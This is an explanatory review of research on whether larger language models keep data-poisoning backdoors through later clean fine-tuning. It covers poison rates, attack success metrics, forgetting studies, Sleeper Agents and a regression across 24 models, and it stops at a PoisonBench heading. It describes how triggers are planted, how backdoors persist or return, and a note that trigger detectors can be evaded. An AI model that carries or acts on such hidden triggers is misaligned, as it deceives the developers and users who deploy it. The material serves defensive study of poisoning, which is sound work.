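# Do larger language models keep planted backdoors longer? Model size and backdoor persistence through later fine-tuning

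## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to survive fine-tuning

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a word, phrase or other pattern). The model otherwise answers normally, but the trigger may make it write gibberish, switch from English to German or, if it can use a command line, run a command the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes backdoor poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

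Developers rarely release a model right after its first round of training. They train it further, usually on data they have chosen with some care, and this can weaken or remove a backdoor. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether backdoors last longer in larger models.

### How developers train a language model

The question concerns decoder-only models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. GPT, Llama, Pythia and Qwen models work this way, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the design as the most common among modern systems.

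A model contains large matrices of numbers, called parameters or weights. Model size is the number of weights, so a 7B model has seven billion. Training changes only these weights. Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that subtracting the old matrices from the new ones gives exactly what a round of training did. A backdoor is therefore somewhere among the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, not in a separate piece of code that a developer could find and delete. Further training can change any of these weights.

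The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in a collection of text, much of it from the web, that is far too large to check by hand. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the model usable. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts with the desired answers. Preference training then uses human judgements about which of two answers is better. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO drops the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers directly, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify.

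Any of these stages can use full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added low-rank weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After LoRA, the weights that held a backdoor remain in the model unchanged, and the added weights can at most override them.

Clean training means any later training on data that contains no poisoned samples. Such data normally doesn't contain the trigger either, so no example in it corrects the planted behaviour. When a backdoor fades under clean training, this is a side effect of the model learning something else.

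### Counting poison, counting success

An attacker plants a backdoor with poisoned samples, which are training documents or examples that tie the trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. The poison count is the number of these samples, and the poison rate is their share of all the training data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes the rate as M/N, for M poisoned samples out of N in total. The same count gives a different rate when the dataset changes size. For instance, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes a test with 20 poisoned samples in datasets of different sizes, where the rate falls as the researchers add clean examples. Pretraining studies usually measure the rate in tokens, because documents vary so much in length.

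The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. ASR alone can mislead because, if the planted behaviour is writing gibberish, a broken model that always writes gibberish would score 100%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) therefore also report a false triggering rate, which is how often the behaviour appears without the trigger.

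How well a backdoor appears to survive fine-tuning can depend on how researchers count a success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each prompt 32 times and, for its headline figure, counts the prompt as a success if any attempt shows the behaviour. The paper reasonably argues that an AI agent in daily use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But if single attempts succeed 7% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of 32 succeeds about 90% of the time. Clean training that cut the single-attempt rate from 50% to 7% would remove most of the backdoor by that measure, but would lower the 32-attempt figure only from about 100% to 90%. The paper also reports single-attempt rates, and any comparison across studies has to check which measure it is using.

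### Susceptibility and persistence

The question of whether larger models keep backdoors better combines two properties, susceptibility and persistence. Susceptibility is how few poisoned samples, or how little training, a model needs to learn the behaviour. Persistence is how much of the behaviour remains after later clean training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The definitions don't link the two, so a model could be easy to poison and recover quickly, or hard to poison and recover slowly.

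Careful studies distinguish how susceptible a model is to backdoors from whether those backdoors survive fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports separately that larger models are more susceptible, possibly because they follow instructions better, and that backdoors can survive continued fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known work on model size, does not assess how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic post-training, and it describes earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

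For persistence a convenient measure is the retained share:

retained share = (ASR after − b) / (ASR before − b)

"Before" and "after" refer to clean training, and b is the rate at which an unpoisoned model shows the same behaviour on the same triggered inputs. A value of 1 means the whole backdoor survived, and 0 means the model now behaves like an unpoisoned one. The value can exceed 1 if later training strengthens the behaviour.

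The baseline b accounts for planted behaviours that also occur in unpoisoned models. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the behaviour was a very specific command that unpoisoned models never produced, so b was zero. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, b can be higher because ordinary models sometimes comply anyway. If b is 25%, an ASR of 30% after clean training means the backdoor adds five percentage points. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses the same comparison, defining an attack as persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training relative to unpoisoned models. This definition classifies an attack as persistent or not, while the retained share measures how much of the backdoor's effect remains. Clean training can also change the baseline, in which case each ASR needs its own b.

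Many papers report the final ASR instead. Zhan and colleagues define persistence that way, and it is the right number for a developer who wants to know how dangerous the finished model is. But it is a poor guide to the effect of size, because it depends on both how firmly the attacker planted the behaviour and how much of it clean training removed. In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model each receive 200 poisoned samples and then identical clean training, and b is 2%.

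| Invented figures | Small model (1B) | Large model (10B) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples needed to reach 97% ASR | 500 | 200 |
| ASR before clean training, with 200 samples | 42% | 97% |
| ASR after clean training | 26% | 40% |
| Retained share | (26 − 2) / (42 − 2) = 0.60 | (40 − 2) / (97 − 2) = 0.40 |

The large model is more susceptible because it learns the backdoor from fewer than half as many samples. It also loses more of the backdoor, 60% against 40%. Its final ASR is still higher, so looking only at that row would suggest that the large model keeps backdoors better. A stricter experiment would give the small model its 500 samples, so that both models start at 97%, and then compare them. Otherwise, the difference in loss could arise because weakly planted backdoors fade at a different rate from strong ones.

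Researchers cannot always calculate persistence by dividing ASR after fine-tuning by ASR before it. Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to measure most of their attacks before post-training, because the poisoned documents imitate conversations and a pretrained model does not yet hold conversations. Hu and colleagues had the same problem. Their ASR was low after pretraining and rose during SFT, once the model had learned the chat format, so the earlier ASR is not a meaningful baseline. Their final ASR increased with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they suggest that larger models retain the planted association better through post-training. Final ASR alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, because the same pattern would appear if larger models were more susceptible to the poisoning in the first place.

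ASR can also fall while the model still responds to the trigger. Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor on top of an existing one, as a possible defence. In some runs the original trigger then set off the newer behaviour instead, which lowers both the ASR for the original behaviour and the retained share.

### Why the poison rate falls as models grow

How much data a model trains on usually depends on its size. The standard reference is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters to find the best use of a fixed computing budget. They concluded that the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. "Chinchilla-optimal"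 has since meant training at about that ratio.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as the amount of computation grows. A model's prediction error can be written as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D. Experiments show that α and β are nearly equal. If they are treated as equal, the error for a given amount of computation is lowest when A/N^α = B/D^α. This gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the amount of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A give the familiar ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

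Twenty tokens per parameter is still a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it more as a calibration on real training runs than as a number that follows cleanly from the fitted constants. It notes that GPT-3 trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while developers now deliberately train some small models on far more than 20 because small models are cheap to run. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which better data lowers the best ratio.

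When training data grows in proportion to model size, doubling the model halves the poison rate for a fixed number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues trained at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model's poison rate was about a twentieth of the smaller one's, yet the same 250 documents were enough to backdoor both models.

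Earlier work mostly measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. At a fixed poison rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need some 7,000 documents of that length to poison the smaller model and about 155,000 to poison the larger. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because few attackers could place that much text.

The Chinchilla rule also matters for persistence. A poisoned document seen a tenth of the way through pretraining is followed by roughly twenty times more clean text in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 600-million one. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining gradually weakens a backdoor. No comparable rule ties the amount of fine-tuning data to model size.

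### Who needs the answer

A developer who pretrains on web text has to worry about both susceptibility and persistence. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a website. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia shortly before the regular snapshots that end up in training data. Post-training data is usually private and curated, so the realistic sequence is poisoning during pretraining followed by clean SFT and preference training. The developer therefore needs to know whether a small number of poisoned documents can plant a behaviour that survives those later stages.

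For a developer who adapts someone else's model, persistence matters far more than susceptibility, because the attacker controlled the planting and could keep adding poisoned samples until the backdoor worked nearly every time. Adapting another developer's model is common. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding-software company Cursor built from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. In the scenario of *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), an attacker publishes the poisoned model on a third-party platform, and the people who download it know neither the trigger nor how the attacker trained the model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

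Tools that search for triggers exist, but they cannot yet be relied on. Khilar's method identifies part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters, and shows that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. For larger models, the fine-tuning a developer already planned to do may be the only step that could remove a backdoor.

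Developers can trust that cleaning more if larger models lose more of a backdoor than smaller ones do, because a reassuring test on a small model then errs on the safe side. If larger models lose less, the same test understates the danger in the model the developer ships. The largest models that Souly and colleagues pretrained have 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned has 30 billion, so developers have to extrapolate from the trend for anything bigger.

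## 2020 to 2023: what research on forgetting suggested about larger models

Between 2020 and 2023, there was almost no direct evidence on whether larger language models keep backdoors longer. Many papers studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Clean training weakens a backdoor through the same process, so results on forgetting could be used to predict how long backdoors last. Some of them suggested that larger models would keep backdoors longer, and others suggested that they would not.

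### Backdoors in a small model fade as the clean data grows

Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to erode backdoors, so in 2020 they designed an attack specifically to keep a backdoor in place while a user fine-tunes the model. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues measured how much clean data it takes to remove a backdoor.

Shen and colleagues used BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters. Unlike a decoder-only model, BERT reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers that a small added classifier can use. They planted nine triggers in one copy, then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. For this test, they counted how many times the trigger had to appear in a review before the classification flipped, and did not report an ASR. A higher count means a weaker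 backdoor.

With small datasets, most triggers worked as well as before. At 128,000 reviews, most began to weaken and the model had largely forgotten some of them. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. Shen and colleagues thought this gave users little protection, because most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples.

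Repeating the same data weakened the triggers much less than training on new data did. Over 25 passes through one dataset, the triggers weakened a little and then levelled off. At the paper's default of 8,000 reviews, the model processed 200,000 reviews in those 25 passes, more than the 128,000 at which triggers began to fail when every review was new. Shen and colleagues explain that the model converges after the first few passes and its weights then hardly change, whereas new examples keep changing them.

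The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show whether a model fifty times larger would need more or less clean data to lose the same backdoor.

### Evidence that larger models forget less

The strongest evidence that larger models forget less came from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer pretrained models on about 14 million labelled images, then fine-tuned them on two small tasks in sequence. In the main experiment, the first task was to tell apart five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and the second used five other kinds. While learning the second task, a model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

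A model can avoid forgetting by learning little of the new task. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates (the size of each weight update) and many stopping points, and compared models by the best first-task accuracy they reached at each level of second-task accuracy. Larger models did better on that comparison too.

They also found that size alone did not reduce forgetting. When they trained ResNets, an older type of image model, from scratch without the 14 million images, larger ones forgot about as much as smaller ones. Pretrained ResNets forgot much less, even when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped their first-task training early so that they started from the same accuracy as the ResNets trained from scratch.

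Ramasesh and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on how a model represents different inputs internally. If two classes of image produce very similar internal activity, a weight change that helps with one will disturb the other. They measured this overlap on a scale where values near zero mean that the two representations are almost independent. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in the pretrained version, and among pretrained models it fell as size increased. This suggests that a larger model might store its response to a backdoor trigger further from what clean training changes, but that is an extrapolation because they did not study backdoors.

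An appendix to the paper comes closer to the case of a backdoor planted during pretraining, because it reports how well models still performed their pretraining task after fine-tuning on another. Accuracy often fell sharply. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, the smallest vision transformer (an image model with an architecture similar to that of language models) fell from 27.2% to 0.9% on the original task, which has about 26,000 categories, keeping about 3% of its accuracy. The largest fell from 47.7% to 30.2%, keeping about 63%. But ResNets of every size lost nearly all of their accuracy, so the type of model mattered at least as much as the number of parameters.

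Ramasesh and colleagues ran one preliminary test on decoder-only language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for 1,500 weight updates on film reviews, then 10,000 on Wikipedia, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. The best combined score on the two kinds of text improved with size. This is weaker evidence than the image results because larger language models predict almost any text better, and a combined score does not separate that advantage from better retention.

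*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) similarly reported that the width of a network's layers has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting, with wider networks forgetting less.

Forgetting a task differs from forgetting particular training examples, and a backdoor starts as a set of particular examples. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) studied how models forget particular examples in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They added a few unusual examples to a model's training, continued training without them, and ran a privacy attack to try to detect whether the model had seen them. They also trained a model that never saw those examples, which plays the same role as the unpoisoned model in the retained share.

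Jagielski and colleagues compared forgetting in four ResNets trained on images, the largest with about four times as many parameters as the smallest. All four forgot moderately difficult examples at about the same speed. The largest forgot difficult examples more slowly than the other three, which hardly differed from one another. The researchers suspect that even the smallest model was large enough to memorise a great deal, which would hide any effect of size. They also trained a decoder-only language model, but at only one size, 110 million parameters, so the size comparison covers only image models.

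### Evidence that larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend in BLOOMZ, a multilingual decoder-only model of the kind that matters here. They fine-tuned four sizes of it on five tasks in a row, including simplifying sentences and writing headlines, and after each task tested general abilities that the new training did not cover. Their forgetting score is the average drop across the five rounds of testing, as a percentage of the model's original score. The table gives their figures for domain knowledge and reading comprehension, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

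| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge, before → after | Knowledge, forgetting score | Reading, before → after | Reading, forgetting score | Reading, share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% → 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 18.0% | 0.19 |
| 1.7B | 28.7% → 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 24.3% | 0.29 |
| 3B | 30.0% → 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27.6% | 0.27 |
| 7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 26.8% | 0.34 |

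Models of all four sizes lost practically all the domain knowledge that the test could detect. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and all four models ended within about a point of that. The forgetting score nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the smallest started only two points above guessing and had almost nothing to lose, while the largest started eight points above.

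The reading test also has four options per question, but the models finished above the guessing level, so a retained share is meaningful here. The last column shows that share, using the 25% guessing level as the baseline b. The 1.1B model kept 19% of its above-chance ability and the 7.1B model kept 34%. By this calculation the larger models generally forgot a smaller share, although they lost more percentage points. The January 2025 revision by Luo and colleagues still reports more forgetting at larger sizes, but it limits the claim to the 1B to 7B range and suggests that the larger models' higher starting scores may be the cause.

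Training history could matter more than size. Luo and colleagues compared LLaMA 7B with Alpaca 7B, the same model after general instruction tuning. LLaMA's forgetting score for domain knowledge was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%, a wider gap than between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models. They tested only one order of tasks and no model above 7.1B. They speculate that models of 70B or more may need smaller weight changes to learn a new task, which would tend to reduce forgetting at large sizes, the opposite of the trend they found.

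Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to planted behaviour in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*. They used three GPT-2 models, with 334 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B. They first trained each model on safe examples, then fine-tuned it on a mixture in which half the examples were unsafe (biased, for instance) and the rest were safe or unrelated to safety. After fine-tuning it on safe examples again, they tracked how much of the mixture it could still reproduce.

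Models of every size forgot safe and unrelated examples at similar rates. Larger models forgot biased examples faster, while the smallest GPT-2 forgot all kinds equally. The July 2024 version still reports this trend. Larger models therefore forgot more selectively, which is different from forgetting more overall.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognising that a biased answer and an unbiased one are opposites, so training on the unbiased answer undoes the training on the biased one. One of their controls supports this, because models forgot the unsafe examples no faster than unrelated data when the safe examples addressed a different kind of harm.

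The size comparison has two weaknesses. The largest model belongs to a different family from the other three and was pretrained on different data. Zhao and colleagues also measure forgetting as an absolute fall, and larger models had learned the biased examples faster, so they may have had more to forget. The second weakness also affects Luo and colleagues' scores.

### From ordinary forgetting to a hidden trigger

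These results support the general expectation that enough new training data will usually erode what a model learned earlier, even if the new data is unrelated. They are much less useful for predicting how size affects a backdoor, because clean training rarely involves the planted behaviour.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on unbiased answers, every example trained the model against giving biased ones. Clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, so how much the backdoor fades should depend on how much that training changes the weights that respond to the trigger. Shen and colleagues saw a hint of this in BERT. Triggers made of opinion words, which the review classifier had to rely on, generally weakened more than triggers made of neutral words. How often a trigger word appeared in the clean reviews made no consistent difference.

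Even if larger models separate different inputs more cleanly, they could therefore keep a backdoor longer or lose it faster. A larger model might keep triggered inputs so distinct from ordinary ones that clean training leaves the backdoor intact, as the overlap measurements of Ramasesh and colleagues would suggest. Or it might treat the planted behaviour as the opposite of what the clean examples show and unlearn it faster, as Zhao and colleagues found for bias. The outcome could depend on the behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests resembles something that safety training explicitly opposes, but an ordinary fine-tuning set contains little that resembles a backdoor that switches the answer from English to German.

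Jagielski and colleagues inserted random sequences into the pretraining of a 110-million-parameter language model. These sequences are probably the closest thing in this literature to a rarely triggered behaviour. Nothing in the later text contradicted them, yet within 10,000 steps the model was no better than chance at identifying them. The comparison with backdoors is loose, because the model had memorised the sequences only weakly and had to recall exact strings, whereas a backdoor is a rule learned from many different samples. Jagielski and colleagues also found that models forget an example more slowly when it appears more often in training, which may help backdoors persist, since most are planted with hundreds of poisoned samples.

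The learning rate also affects how fast a model forgets. In the image experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, models forgot examples much more slowly if they saw them just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because every later update was a tenth of the size. Developers typically use a lower learning rate for fine-tuning than for pretraining, so a backdoor planted during pretraining may also fade more slowly, whatever the model's size.

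A model can also stop showing a behaviour while its weights still retain traces of it. For images repeated ten times, accuracy settled after about 20,000 steps at a level that suggested complete forgetting, but the privacy attack could still identify them with about 70% precision. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they alternated unsafe and safe fine-tuning. The models seemed to forget the unsafe examples after each safe round, but recovered them immediately when unsafe training resumed. An ASR near zero after clean training shows that the trigger does not work at that moment, but gives less assurance that further fine-tuning won't bring the backdoor back. None of these experiments tested whether that risk grows with model size.

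### An early test on models with billions of parameters

Kandpal et al. (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, tested backdoor removal directly, in models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. Their attack targeted in-context learning, in which a user describes a task or gives a few examples in the prompt and the model performs it without further training. The trigger makes the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice on a task the attacker has chosen. Because the attacker cannot know how users will phrase their prompts, Kandpal et al. count a backdoor as successful only if it works with every reasonable prompt and the model stays as accurate as the original on normal inputs and on other tasks.

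Fine-tuning could remove the backdoors in as few as 500 steps if the defender had access to the weights. Kandpal et al. could not find a defence that worked by changing the prompt alone, so a user who could reach the model only through an online service had no equivalent remedy.

Five hundred steps is a small amount of training. If each step used 32 examples, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model would see 16,000 examples, an eighth of the 128,000 at which the triggers in BERT began to fail. This difference doesn't show that larger models lose backdoors faster, because Shen and colleagues built their attack to carry over into whatever task a user fine-tuned for, and the two studies planted different behaviours in different kinds of model.

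Kandpal et al. summarise the result with one figure for the whole range of sizes, which does not show whether the 6-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor longer than the 1.3-billion one. A test that ends in complete removal could hardly show this anyway, since every model then has a retained share of zero. To detect an effect of size, researchers would have to measure attack success rate at several points before the backdoor disappears, or use a backdoor that is harder to remove.

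## 2024: reports that larger models learn planted behaviour faster and keep it longer

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive later safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both point out that Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors after pretraining, so the result may not hold for backdoors that a model learns from poisoned web text.

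That result is about persistence, while the other studies of this period that compared model sizes measured susceptibility. Later papers have not always distinguished the two. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues among work suggesting that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, alongside a study that never trained its models on clean data after poisoning them.

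### Fine-tuning 24 models on contaminated data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All 24 had already gone through safety training. They came from eight series, each a set of models that one developer released together at different sizes: three generations of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and one of Yi.

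Bowen and colleagues built three contaminated datasets, each of which stands for a different way that bad data could reach a model:

- **Harmful QA** mixes ordinary passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. It represents someone who deliberately fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
- **Sentiment Steering** mixes the same kind of book passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden. There is no attacker here, only a developer who collected news articles carelessly and ended up with one side of the argument.
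- **Code Backdoor** mixes secure solutions to programming tasks with solutions that contain a security hole. The year given in the prompt determines which kind the model sees. It represents an attacker who leaves poisoned material where a developer will collect it.

Of the three datasets, only Code Backdoor plants a backdoor in the sense used here, because the behaviour it trains depends on a trigger. The other two change the model's behaviour for everyone.

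Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so a model saw at most 100 different poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) and scored it after each one. They used LoRA throughout, with the same rank for every model by default. At a fixed rank, the added weights grow in proportion to the width of a layer, while the original matrices grow with its square, so LoRA trains a smaller share of a larger model. Bowen and colleagues doubt that full fine-tuning would give a substantially different trend, but they did not test it.

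### How they scored harmful behaviour

For Harmful QA, Bowen and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model 50 harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and answers that complied scored higher if they were specific and convincing. For Sentiment Steering, they used 50 questions about Biden held out of the training data. Scores ranged from −1, for a specific and persuasive answer in his favour, to 1, for an equally specific and persuasive answer against him.

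For Code Backdoor, each model attempted 100 new programming tasks twice, once with each year in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues searched the code for the security hole and had GPT-4o mini rate the code's quality. Good secure code scores −1, useless code 0 and good vulnerable code 1.

All three scores rise with competence as well as with bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a model can be misused only if it is both willing and able to do harm. But it complicates comparisons between model sizes. If a small and a large model both stop refusing after fine-tuning, the large one will usually write a more specific and convincing answer and so score higher, even if the poison changed both equally. Souly and colleagues had this problem in mind when they chose switching from English to German as the planted behaviour for some of their tests, because a model's general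 ability hardly affects whether it switches language.

Bowen and colleagues' main measure is the learned score, which is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. The retained share similarly subtracts b, but b comes from an unpoisoned model rather than from the same model before fine-tuning. Work that Bowen and colleagues cite has shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken safety training, so some of the learned score on Harmful QA may come from the harmless book passages rather than the poison.

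### The regression on model size

To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

learned score = α(series) + γ(poison rate) + β · log N

N is the number of parameters. Each series has its own constant α and each poison rate has its own constant γ, so the slope β depends on differences between larger and smaller models within a series, not on overall differences between series such as Llama and Qwen. A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The table gives β, with the p-value in brackets (the chance of a slope at least that far from zero if size had no effect).

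| Dataset | Has a trigger | β after 1 epoch | β after 3 epochs | β after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | No | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Sentiment Steering | No | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code Backdoor | Yes | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.024 (0.129) |

The slopes are all positive but modest. If the regressions use the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on Harmful QA after five epochs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a base-10 logarithm, the difference would be 0.06. For Code Backdoor, the natural logarithm gives a difference of about 0.055 on a scale twice as long.

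The evidence is weakest for the one dataset with a trigger. Its slope is not significant at the 5% level after any epoch, and its lowest p-value is 0.056, after the second. Bowen and colleagues therefore call the backdoor result inconclusive but suggestive. Their broader claim, that larger models are significantly more susceptible to data poisoning, depends on the other two datasets, which change a model's behaviour generally rather than only when a trigger is present.

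Bowen and colleagues also checked whether model size has a smaller effect at lower poison rates. If it did, the trend would matter less in practice, since attackers can rarely supply as much as 1% of a dataset. After one epoch, the effect of size was weaker at lower poison rates for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. By the third epoch, this pattern had disappeared for Harmful QA and reversed for Sentiment Steering, and it never appeared for Code Backdoor. Bowen and colleagues present the check as exploratory. The poison rates they used differ only by a factor of four, and the lowest, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the rate used for the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained.

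### Gemma 2 runs against the trend

In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight estimates is likely to be extreme partly by luck. They therefore used a method that pulls each series' estimate towards the others, and pulls noisy estimates more.

After this correction, the slope for Gemma 2 after five epochs was −0.063 on Harmful QA and −0.141 on Sentiment Steering, with probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slope is negative. On Code Backdoor it was −0.011, with a probability of only 64%. A second correction method gave similar results, and its 95% interval for Code Backdoor, −0.106 to 0.050, includes zero. Gemma 2 therefore goes clearly against the trend on the two datasets without a trigger, but shows no clear trend in either direction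 on the actual backdoor.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison, since it learned more bad behaviour than other models of about its size. In that case, the larger Gemma 2 models would have no special resistance.

Without Gemma 2, the slope becomes significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except Code Backdoor after the first, where it is marginal. Excluding Gemma 2 is a reasonable way to show how much one series matters, but a poor reason to treat the backdoor trend as established, because Gemma 2 is the series that did not fit it. Bowen and colleagues make the point conditionally, for readers who think other developers are unlikely to produce a series like Gemma 2, though that likelihood is hard to judge from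 one exception in eight series.

They became interested in the question partly because of an earlier, more ambiguous test by Wan and colleagues (2023), who poisoned T5 models of three sizes. T5 is not decoder-only, because it uses separate parts of the network to read the input and write the output. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, was the hardest to poison in one of the two attacks, and the largest, with 11 billion, was the hardest in the other.

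### Poisoned human feedback at 7 and 13 billion parameters

Other studies found no clear effect of size. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the preference training of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In their attack, an annotator whom the developer pays to compare answers falsifies some of the comparisons so that a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.

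Rando and Tramèr measured the damage at both stages of PPO. The reward model, which is trained first, should score the safer of two answers higher. Without poison, it did so for about 73% of the triggered test pairs at 7 billion parameters and 76% at 13 billion. With 0.5% of the comparisons falsified, or 212 conversations, the figures fell to 42.5% and 45.1%. Below 50%, the reward model usually preferred the harmful answer when the trigger was present. At a poison rate of 3%, the larger model was worse affected, at 29.5% against 38.2% for the smaller one, and at 10% the two were nearly equal again, at 28.4% and 27.2%. These figures show no consistent difference between the two sizes.

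In the second stage, the language model trains against the poisoned reward model. Rando and Tramèr varied the size of the language model but always used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to save computation. The backdoor appeared at both sizes once the poison rate reached 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. They concluded that robustness to poisoning did not depend on model size in their experiments. They were more cautious about reward models, saying that tests on larger ones would be necessary to confirm this.

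That caution applies to the second stage as well, because the larger model, at 13 billion parameters, is less than twice the size of the smaller one, at 7 billion. If the slope that Bowen and colleagues found for Harmful QA held here, and the logarithm is natural, the expected difference between the two models would be about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rando and Tramèr tried only a handful of poison rates to find where the backdoor emerged, so they probably would not have detected a difference that small. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other.

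Rando and Tramèr describe the attack as having to survive both stages, but the second stage is not clean training. The developer reuses the prompts from the first stage, including those that contain the trigger, and the corrupted reward model still rewards harmful answers to them. The tenfold gap between the 0.5% that corrupts a reward model and the 5% that corrupts the final model therefore shows how hard it is to pass a behaviour from one model to another through reinforcement learning, rather than a loss of persistence. No clean training followed, so a retained share cannot be calculated.

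### PoisonBench: 22 models and two kinds of attack

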